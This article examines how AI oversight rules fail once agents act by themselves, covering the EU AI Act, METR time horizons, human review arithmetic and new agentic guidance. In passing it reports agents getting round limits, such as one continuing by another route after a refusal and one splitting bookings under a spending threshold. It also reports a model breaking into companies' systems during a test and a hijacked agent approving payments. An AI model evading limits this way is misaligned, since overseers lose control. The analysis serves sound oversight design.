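# Designing AI oversight rules that stay valid as capabilities shift quickly

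## What an oversight rule consists of, and what changed when AI agents arrived

An oversight rule for AI is any written requirement, in a law, a technical standard or an organisation's own policy, meant to keep an AI system's risks under human control. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains many such rules. Another example is a hospital's requirement that a radiologist look at every scan the software has marked as clear. Legislators and companies wrote many of these rules when an AI system answered a question and a person decided what to do with the answer. AI systems now also act by themselves over many steps, and their capabilities change within months. Anyone drafting a rule therefore faces the problem of keeping it effective after the system it covers has fundamentally changed.

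### The five parts of a rule

An oversight rule can be a single sentence, such as "a person must approve every email the AI drafts." A letting agency, which manages rented flats for their owners, might adopt this rule. When a tenant writes that the boiler has failed, the AI drafts a reply, and a clerk reads the draft, corrects it and sends it.

A working rule has five parts, but that sentence states only three of them. The *scope* is the set of systems the rule covers, here "the AI", meaning the drafting software the agency bought. The *trigger* is the event or condition that makes the duty apply, here the appearance of a draft. The *duty* is what someone must then do, here read and approve the draft. The *evidence* is whatever would let an outsider, such as a flat's owner or a court, check that the clerk did so. The sentence provides for none, but suppose the mail system stores the clerk's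 name beside each message. The *revision procedure* specifies who may change the rule and when. At this agency, the manager rereads all the office policies every January.

Each part can fail while the others work. If the clerk reads every draft carefully but the mail system deletes its records after a week, the agency has met the duty but cannot prove it. If the agency buys a second drafting tool and nobody thinks of it as "the AI", the duty, the evidence and the January review still work for the first tool, but they don't cover the half of the letters drafted with the second.

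This is quite a good rule, though, while the software only writes drafts. Following it takes a minute or two per letter, and a bad draft harms nobody until a person sends it. The software is *assistive AI*, meaning that it produces an answer, draft or score, and a person decides whether to use it. The rule works because someone already makes that decision as part of the office routine, so the rule only has to attach a duty to it.

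### When the AI sends the email itself

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions, with limited human supervision. The tools are other software, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment system. The same model can serve as assistive AI in one office and as an agent in another, and the only difference may be a setting.

Suppose in February the agency's supplier adds an agent mode. The manager connects the agent to the mailbox, the calendar and a contractors' booking site, and gives it the goal of getting repairs done. When a boiler fails, the agent now writes to three plumbers, compares their quotes, books one, tells the tenant when to be at home, and moves another tenant's appointment to make room.

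The trigger is the first part of the rule to fail. The agent composes and sends in one operation, so no draft waits to be checked, and on a literal reading the duty never arises. The manager could read the rule more broadly and count every outgoing message as a draft, but then the duty would arise perhaps several hundred times a day, and a clerk who used to correct letters would work through a queue of approvals. The clerk would also see the messages one at a time. A careful person would worry that the agent has taken the most expensive quote, or that it has committed the agency to £9,000 of work since Monday, but each email to the plumbers is unobjectionable and no single one shows either problem.

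The scope also has gaps. "Every email" doesn't cover the booking the agent made through a web form or the calendar entry it moved, and a mistake in either can leave a tenant waiting for a plumber on the wrong day. The log is no longer reliable evidence of oversight, because a month in which the agent acted without approval looks the same as a month in which nobody used the AI. The revision procedure won't catch these problems soon, because the manager will next reread the policy eleven months after the agent mode arrived.

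The rule was meant to ensure that someone at the agency answers for what goes out in its name, and that purpose still holds. But the rule specifies only a step in the office routine that happened to serve that purpose, and the AI agent removed that step.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the same failure in legislation. It argues that regulatory frameworks have treated AI systems as static artefacts that affect the world through a human user, and that agents by definition break this assumption. The paper opens with a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for profit. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that people wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. At one point it proposed to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and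 a red tie, and when told it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team.

Gardhouse and colleagues grant that the money involved was trivial, and models have improved a great deal since, but the failure is still instructive. A supervisor approving sales one by one would have had little reason to stop any particular discount, since shops often give them. The loss came from the pattern of discounts. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. Performance improved substantially in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its results in one setting did not reliably show how it would perform in another.

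### How quickly agents' abilities are changing

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR expresses ability as a *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. For most tasks METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. From the results METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length. A curve of this kind can take the form

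p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b determines how steeply success falls away as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because when t equals h the chance is exactly one half.

So a two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon can still fail at some two-hour tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

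Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the horizon of a leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was a little under an hour. They estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's figures in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The estimated doubling time thus fell by about half, but an exact growth factor between the two horizons would mean little because they were measured on different sets of tasks. METR had to add longer tasks to measure the newer models.

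These results may carry over only partly to a letting agency, because the tasks are mostly software work whose results a computer can check. Models do worse on work that needs judgment. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave) and that its staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for an agent that books plumbers. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who used figures from inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind to calculate that the horizon for real work at 80% reliability is roughly 16 and nine minutes respectively.

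The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is probably also more useful to someone writing a rule, because it indicates roughly how long a description of "what AI can do" will stay true.

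### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Long before AI agents, people who study technology and law called part of this difficulty the *pacing problem*, meaning that law changes more slowly than technology. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, has the phrase in its subtitle. A legislature has to draft, consult, negotiate and vote, and then give people time to comply. The EU AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024. Even the letting agency's yearly review, which is frequent by legislative standards, looks slow if horizons double every 3.6 months, because they would grow about tenfold between reviews.

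Tasks that are ten times longer aren't necessarily ten times as dangerous, and a rule that changes slowly isn't always a bad one. People who must comply with a rule need some assurance that it will be the same next year. A rule against threatening tenants also stays valid however fast the software improves, because it doesn't describe the software. The pacing problem affects the parts of a rule that depend on how the technology works at the time of writing, such as the word "drafts".

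Making rules sooner and changing them faster would address slowness, but not a second problem, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the book on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This is *Collingridge's dilemma*. In the agent's first week, the manager of the letting agency could easily switch it off, but has no complaint to point to. A year later there is a file of complaints, but two clerks have left, the plumbers take bookings only through the agent, and nobody remembers how the old diary worked.

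Collingridge proposed ways to handle the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling observe that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his answers. His recommendations included keeping options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and managing entrenchment, the process by which other things come to depend on the technology. For the agency, that might mean keeping one clerk in practice at arranging repairs by hand and capping what the agent can spend in a week. Knowledge about similar decisions can also help people avoid big mistakes before they have any experience of the technology. The manager, for example, presumably knows something about what goes wrong when a new employee gets a company credit card.

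AI agents complicate Collingridge's sequence of an early stage followed by a late one, because an office that uses agents can be in both at once. Its routines already depend on the agent, but the model inside the agent may be a few weeks old, and nobody in the office has seen how it behaves.

### Three designs

Rule-makers can choose from three broad designs, which differ mainly in what causes the duties to change. A single law or policy can mix them.

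A *static checklist* is a fixed list of requirements that someone checks once or at long intervals. The letting agency would draw one up before switching the agent on. It would require that a named member of staff is responsible for the agent, the clerks have been trained, the mail system keeps its records for a year, and the agent has no access to the tenants' deposits. The manager would check each item and sign the list, then do the same the following January. The list would not change between those dates, even if the supplier changed the software.

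In a *capability-triggered rule*, duties begin or grow when a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a specified level of AI ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. The agency might require just spot checks while the AI can only write letters, and add a spending limit and a second signature once an evaluation shows that it can take a repair from complaint to invoice without help. Someone then has to run that evaluation on each new version. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy follows this design, tying the company's safeguards to what its own models can do. Where ability is hard to test directly, a rule-maker may use a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk, such as the amount of computing used to train the model.

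*Continuously updated governance* means revising the rules and the compliance evidence on a short, regular cycle or as conditions change. FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services, has moved from control lists towards this design. In the letting agency, the mail and booking systems would produce a daily record of messages sent, money committed and complaints received. Every Friday the manager would read these records and widen or narrow what the AI agent may do the next week. Any mistaken booking above £500 would suspend the agent's access until someone found the cause.

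## Which systems a rule covers: definitions and intended use

The letting agency's rule failed partly because nobody had defined "the AI". The EU AI Act is more careful, and sets out what it covers in several articles and an annex. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. A *general-purpose AI model* is the Act's term for a model that can do many kinds of task and that developers can build into many systems. The model is the trained component, and the system is the whole product, including its interface and its connections to other software. The European Commission's 2021 proposal used only the risk levels for systems. The Council and the Parliament added the chapter on models during the negotiations, so a product that contains a large model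 now falls under two sets of rules.

The Act has four levels of rules for systems. It bans a few practices, places most of its duties on *high-risk systems*, requires disclosure that some other systems are AI, and leaves the rest alone.

### The definition of an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input what to produce, such as a prediction, text, recommendation or decision. Most of these terms are broad. The definition sets no upper limit on autonomy and doesn't require a system to adapt. But the requirement that a system "infers" excludes software that only follows instructions somebody wrote, such as a mailbox rule that moves every message containing "boiler" to the repairs folder.

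Suppose the letting agency is in Dublin, where the Act applies. Its supplier has taken a model from a large AI company, connected it to a mailbox, a calendar and a web browser, and sells the result as an agent for "all your office work". Under the Act, the supplier is the *provider*, because it supplies the system under its own name, and the agency is the *deployer*, because it uses the system in its work. The agent reads a tenant's complaint, works out what to do and books a plumber, so it meets every part of the definition. It doesn't fall under the bans, which cover nine practices such as social scoring and harmful manipulation.

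### The test by intended use

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk in either of two situations. The first is when the AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already subjects to an outside check, as with some AI for robot-assisted surgery. The office agent does not fall into this group. The second is when the system has a use listed in Annex III, which gives a closed list of uses in each of eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement.

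The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, explain how to apply the list. Classification depends on a system's *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documents. Providers therefore classify their own products, largely by how they describe them, under the supervision of national authorities. Two identical programs can end up in different classes if their providers describe different uses for them.

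Classifying systems by intended use works well for software with one job, since a company can hardly sell a CV sorter without saying that it sorts CVs. It works less well for an agent sold for "all your office work". Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class just by stating a harmless purpose, or whether authorities may look at how customers actually use the agent.

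The draft guidelines close much of that gap. Where a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service won't exclude CV sorting if the advertising shows the agent doing it. On this strict reading, the office agent as now sold is high-risk before any customer uses it for anything sensitive. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

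The supplier can take its agent out of the high-risk class by narrowing the description. If it rewrites the brochure, manual and contract to limit the agent to correspondence, appointments and repairs, and to exclude recruitment and credit checks, the high-risk duties don't apply. For Annex III uses, those duties start only in December 2027. The agent still has to meet the Act's transparency rules, so tenants must be able to learn that they are dealing with an AI.

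Even then, the agent could become high-risk more easily than the manager might expect. The employment entry in Annex III also covers self-employed people, and many plumbers are self-employed. The European Commission's draft excludes software that only evaluates tenders, so the agent can probably pick the cheapest of three quotes without becoming high-risk. If it starts to prefer plumbers who answer quickly and have good ratings, it is judging the person as well as the offer. The draft treats similar software, which ranks self-employed lawyers by response time and ratings, as high-risk because it allocates work based on personal behaviour.

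### The agency needs a new clerk

Two of the agency's clerks have left, and the manager advertises for a replacement. The 140 applications arrive in a mailbox that the agent can already read. The manager types, "Go through these and give me the best five."

Software that shortlists job applicants is one of the plainest high-risk cases in Annex III. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as its example of high-risk AI in employment, and the draft guidelines describe a tool that produces a list of the "top 5 candidates". The tool is high-risk even if a manager reads all five applications and may reject every one. The Commission reasons that a person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for, so it can't lower the system's class. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a provider can't use that oversight as a reason to avoid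 the other requirements.

Article 6(3) does exempt some systems on the list, if they have no material influence on a decision. Four kinds of task qualify:

- a narrow procedural task
- an improvement to something a person has already finished
- a check for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them
- preparation for an assessment

Under the draft's examples, software could acknowledge applications, find interview times that suit everyone, or check an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register and still be exempt. Ranking applicants is not exempt, and it also amounts to profiling because the software evaluates personal qualities such as likely job performance. Profiling rules out every exemption.

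An agent, however, may combine these tasks, acknowledging an application, ranking it and offering an interview in one run. The Commission's draft would treat linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, and it explicitly mentions agentic AI, so the harmless steps would lose their exemption because they are linked to the ranking. It is unclear how far this goes. One paragraph confines the principle to linked actions with a joint high-risk purpose. Another, read literally, denies the exemption to any listed system that forms part of an agentic one. On that reading, an agent that only arranged interviews would be high-risk, while an ordinary scheduling program that did the same work would not.

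### Who carries the duties

The manager's sentence may also have changed who is responsible for the agent. If the supplier still sells it for all office work, the supplier is the provider of a high-risk system. The supplier must manage the risks, make the system suitably accurate and robust, and put it through a conformity assessment, which establishes whether it meets the Act's requirements. The agency, as the deployer, has fewer duties.

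If the supplier has excluded recruitment, the provider's duties may pass to the deployer. Under Article 25, as amended in 2026 and shown on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk is from then on treated as its provider, and the supplier is no longer the provider of that particular system. A letting agency with a handful of staff would then have a manufacturer's duties for software whose workings it can't inspect.

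The agency would also get little help from the original provider, which normally has to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These obligations do not apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The exclusion that kept the agent out of the high-risk class therefore also releases the provider from helping the agency comply.

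There is a case for giving the agency the provider's duties, since it ignored a clear restriction and a supplier can't fairly answer for every use its customers invent. The prospect of those duties also gives a small firm a strong reason not to use the system for recruitment. But if the firm goes ahead, the duties fall on the party least able to perform them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the companies behind the models generally have the technical expertise and resources, while system providers and deployers know more about the setting in which an AI agent will work. They also note that software companies in the US have sometimes passed risk management on to users who had little practical control over the risks.

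The manager may not even have modified the intended purpose, because the Act defines that purpose by the provider's documents, which the manager hasn't changed. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for a use outside the intended purpose, and typing a forbidden request into an unaltered agent looks at least as much like misuse as modification. If a court treated it as misuse, a system could rank 140 people without anyone having had to assess it as high-risk. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

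The case is harder if the manager writes only, "Find us a new clerk by the end of the month." The agent places the advertisement, reads the replies and, because 140 interviews won't fit in the calendar, invites five people. It has now screened job applicants, a use that the supplier excluded and the manager never mentioned. A court might well hold that delegating hiring includes delegating screening. But a test of intended use works best when a person chose the use, and here the agent chose screening as a way to fill the job.

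### The model inside the agent

The rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the agency does with its agent, and they fall on the company that made the model. They are heavier for a model with *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute serves as one proxy for such capabilities, and a model's autonomy and use of tools can also count towards the classification. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, the companies that make these models assess at least four risks:

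- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The code also calls for testing the model as part of an agent, with tools attached. These tests suit the dangers they address, but a model could do well on all of them and still rank women below men for a clerk's job. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a model company can't fully foresee risks that arise only from a particular combination of agent, tools and workplace.

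It is also uncertain at what stage of a model's life some enforcement powers apply. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. A Commission spokesperson said in September 2026 that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, and the Commission told the same reporter that the model duties run from the start of a large training run until the model's retirement. Since August, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, but experts disagree about whether that power covers a model still in testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act as product legislation, built on concepts such as "placing on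 the market". An AI agent with an internet connection can harm strangers while it is still being tested, which a product such as a lawnmower rarely does before it leaves the factory.

### Do the existing definitions suffice?

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of its AI Act Service Desk, describes the definitions of system and model as "sufficient to cover AI agents", although agents are not a separate category. The page also calls the Commission's considerations "only preliminary at this stage" and leaves room for new strategies if agents need them. The Commission is right about coverage, since the office agent remained an AI system in every version of the example. But the manager also needs to know whether the agent is high-risk and who must do something about it, and neither can be determined from the definitions.

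*AI Agents Under EU Law*, a 2026 working paper by Luca Nannini and eight co-authors, agrees that the Act already covers agents but puts more emphasis on the burden of complying. In a summary with the same title, co-author adamleonsmith argues that an agent's obligations depend on what it does in deployment. The same design carries the full high-risk duties if it screens CVs, but only a transparency duty if it summarises meeting notes. Providers should therefore list every external action, data flow, connected system and affected person before they classify an agent. They must also plan for at least eight other EU laws, including the data protection rules that apply as soon as an agent reads someone's email. The paper's strongest finding is that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

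An inventory of actions is good advice for an agent with a few specialised tools. The office agent's list is short and not very informative, because it only covers reading and sending mail, browsing the web and editing a calendar. Sending an email could mean confirming a plumber's visit or rejecting a job applicant. Another recommendation in the summary, to enforce limits outside the model in the software that grants it access, is more useful here. If job applications go to a mailbox that the agent can't open, it can't read them there, whatever the manager types. The authorities can test limits like these, but can learn only what the supplier intended from a brochure.

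Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents are AI systems under the Act, and they welcome the draft guidelines. But they object that the Act implicitly assumes that people can draw a boundary around a system when they deploy it, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility follows clear roles. The office agent makes all three assumptions doubtful. Its boundary moved when the manager connected it to the contractors' booking site. One typed sentence changed its risks and may also have turned the deployer into a provider.

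The Act makes some allowance for change. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks continuously, and Article 25 provides for shifts in roles. But the drafters seem to have had in mind occasional, deliberate changes, such as a company putting its own name on a product or rebuilding it for a new market. An agent's use can change several times in an afternoon without anyone deciding that it should.

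*Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet, had already raised the question of roles. Werner (2025), in *New Report Urges EU to Clarify Governance of AI Agents*, credits the report to the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), but Gardhouse and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote it, cite it as a publication of The Future Society, a non-profit. In Werner's summary, the report finds it unclear whether the original provider remains responsible for what an agent does by itself after deployment, and calls on the Commission to clarify how to categorise agents. The draft guidelines of May 2026 did some of this, with a fairly firm answer on vague sales descriptions, but they don't settle who is responsible when an agent takes up a high-risk task that neither its supplier nor its user asked for.

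### Why a law can apply and still not fit

The definition in Article 3(1) is *technology-neutral*, meaning it describes what a system does without naming a particular technique or product. The drafters finished it before highly capable agents were in use, but it covers them without the amendment that a law about "chatbots" would have needed.

Duties are harder to write this way than definitions, which only have to identify a system. To say what somebody must do about it, drafters need a fairly specific idea of its inputs, its outputs and what counts as a mistake. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, and its provider must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions. The provider of software that recognises objects in photographs can run it on pictures that people have labelled and count the errors. The correct ranking of 140 people applying to be clerks is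 much less clear. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, give the example of an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, equity and fraud prevention, where no single output is correct. They conclude that the Act "applies to agents in principle, but falls short in practice".

The housing example supports that conclusion only in part, since a simple scoring program would face the same difficulty. Their point about data is more specific to agents. The Act's data rules are written for a finite set of data that the provider can examine and protect before the system goes live. The office agent takes in new personal data with every email. The same mailbox holds a tenant's application for the clerk's job and a message explaining that the tenant's rent was late because of illness. No check before launch could have covered that message. Gardhouse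 and Oueslati add that the Act's main instrument for fair decisions, the fundamental rights impact assessment, does not cover private employment systems, so the agency would not have to carry one out before ranking the applicants.

Neutral wording can also make it harder to notice when a law's duties don't suit a new kind of system. If the Act had covered only chatbots, the first agents would clearly have fallen outside it, and someone would have had to propose an amendment. Because the definition includes agents, the Commission can truthfully report that the law covers them, and the supplier can declare an accurate figure for accuracy that has little bearing on how its agent treats job applicants. A neutral definition is usually still better, but whoever drafts one has to check separately whether the duties suit each new kind of system it covers.

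## Human review duties when the AI acts by itself

Human oversight is the duty in the EU AI Act that depends most on how people and software share the work. Article 14 requires it only for high-risk systems, so it covers the letting agency's AI agent if it ranks applicants for the clerk's job, but not if it only arranges repairs. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

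### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people who oversee a system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces
- interpret its output correctly
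- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These abilities suit a bank employee who sees a credit score, doubts it and approves the loan anyway. The score has no effect until the employee acts, so the employee has time to interpret it and can disregard it without having to undo anything. The clause on automation bias is aimed particularly at systems like this, which supply information or recommendations for a person's decision. An overseer can do much less about an agent that screens 140 applicants and writes to the 135 it has turned down. The letters have already gone out, so the overseer can't simply disregard them, and reversing the rejections means writing to 135 people again.

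Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, except for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it still assumes people can follow what a system is doing in real time and can halt it or undo what it did, and that this kind of control is hard to establish over agents. An agent may act faster than anyone can read, pass work to other agents, and reach decisions in ways nobody fully understands.

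They also doubt two traditional remedies. A kill-switch shuts a system down when specified events occur, but agents get into situations that nobody listed beforehand. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once an agent has done something irreversible. The objection to kill-switches is weaker when a person presses the button, since a person can react to something unforeseen. But the person has to notice the problem in time, and it's not obvious what a safe state would be. If the clerk halts the office agent after it has cancelled one plumber but before it has booked another, the tenant is left without heating.

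The most practical finding by Gardhouse and colleagues is that deployers have no clear duty to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. A provider must either build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must assign competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if certain risks appear. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, but it's uncertain whether that includes setting up a complex oversight arrangement. The gap is presumably narrower if the instructions require a recruiter to confirm each rejection, because an agency that skipped this step would plainly be ignoring them.

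Providers can't explain an agent's likely failures to an overseer without detailed knowledge of the model inside it. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act doesn't require model companies to disclose enough for providers to do this. The EU's code of practice for model companies doesn't discuss emergency stops or other specific ways to control an agent.

### The arithmetic of reviewing every action

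The simplest form of oversight is to have a person approve each action before it happens. The number of reviewers this takes is

R = a × s / 3,600

where a is the number of actions per hour and s is the number of seconds a person needs to review one. Suppose a larger agency, with several thousand flats, runs an agent that takes 400 actions an hour, and each needs 30 seconds of review. That makes 12,000 seconds, or three hours and 20 minutes of reviewing for every hour the agent works. The agency needs more than three full-time reviewers even if they never pause. If each can concentrate for 45 minutes in the hour, it needs five.

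The agency could also employ one reviewer and make the agent wait for review, which would limit it to 120 actions an hour. This would still obey the rule, but the agent could work only as fast as a person can read. Gardhouse and colleagues note that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main attraction of an agent, which is that it works by itself. The remaining option is to keep one reviewer and let the agent run at full speed, which leaves nine seconds to review each action. This is the only option that requires neither more staff nor a slower agent, and a manager under pressure may well drift into it.

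Better models don't shorten the 30 seconds a reviewer needs to judge an action, and they may lengthen it. An agent that can negotiate a maintenance contract takes actions that take longer to judge than those of an agent that can only confirm appointments.

### What people do with approval prompts

Most of the evidence on how people review agents comes from programmers, because coding tools have commonly asked for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. At that rate, a reviewer who sees 400 requests in an hour would refuse 12. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't show that people approve carelessly. To find out whether they do, we would need to know how many requests they should have refused.

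Anthropic thinks attention is part of the explanation. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people gradually stop looking closely at what they approve. In auto mode, a model, rather than the user, screens the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. Anthropic sells the product and advertises that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, so an independent test would be useful.

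People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 study of its users, newcomers let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, that share passed 40% among people with 750 or more sessions, but the rate at which they interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users still seem to supervise, but they approve fewer steps in advance and step in more often when something looks wrong, which is reasonable if mistakes are easy to undo.

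*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and not necessarily because they trust the agent more. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. They wanted to rule out a result, but the prompt only let them reject a command.

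*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. More careful review wouldn't solve the whole problem, because reviewers can't judge a command whose effects are hidden. The 105 cases don't measure how well review works overall, since reports of problems don't show how often reviewers prevented them.

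Having a model screen an agent's actions can reduce the number of approval prompts a user receives. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three arrangements: the user approves every action, a model decides which actions need approval, or the user writes four standing rules beforehand. The agent attempts 18 actions, seven of which go beyond its task. The screening model allows eight and refers ten to the user, including all seven that go too far. This removes nearly half the prompts, but 18 prepared actions are a small test, and the user still has to recognise the seven among the ten. The study also distinguishes what a task requires from what a user wants to be asked about. Somebody who tells an agent to arrange a trip has authorised the ride to the airport, but may still want to see the price before it is booked.

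### What newer guidance puts in its place

In 2026 governments began to publish guidance specifically for agents. Singapore launched a framework on 22 January, according to its digital ministry's statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the framework and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "impractical at scale".

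Also in May, the Australian Signals Directorate released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with two US agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies warn that agents can outpace human monitoring. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) that neither document is binding, but it expects the security guidance to become a practical baseline. Both documents shift much of the human work from the moment of action to setting limits beforehand and checking records afterwards.

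The main limits are on permissions. An agent should have only the access its task needs, and IMDA prefers that other software enforce this, because an agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. One of IMDA's examples is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total it may transfer, and the hardware blocks anything else.

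A limit on the total matters because an agent can get around a limit on single actions by taking many small ones. If the letting agency requires approval only for bookings above £500, its agent can make 18 bookings at exactly £500 and commit £9,000 without asking anybody. A weekly ceiling on total spending would prevent this.

Permissions also need checking after launch. The security agencies describe an organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only on the first day. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, inherits all the agent's permissions and approves payments. The log looks normal because every entry carries the agent's trusted identity. The agencies recommend that access expire when a job is complete and be checked again each time the agent requests something.

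Each agent should also have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and IMDA wants every identity tied to a supervising agent, person or department that is accountable for it. If the letting agency's agent sends mail from the clerk's account, the log will list the clerk as the author of 300 letters on Tuesday, and a flat owner who asks who approved the £9,000 will get the wrong answer.

Actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse still need human approval. IMDA adds unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice the normal length, and anything users have chosen to approve themselves. The security agencies insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

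Dayos, a company whose agent handles its internal IT requests, varies human review by type of request. It scored each type by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

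Even at these proportions, selective approval can require more reviewers than a brief check of every action. If 30% of the larger agency's 400 hourly actions needed approval, one reviewer could just handle those 120 actions at 30 seconds each. But these are the difficult actions, and if a proper decision takes three minutes, the agency needs six reviewers, more than it would need to spend 30 seconds on all 400. One reviewer is enough only if no more than 5% of actions need approval. Selective approval therefore depends on requiring it for few actions, and on permissions that make most actions harmless enough to go ahead without it.

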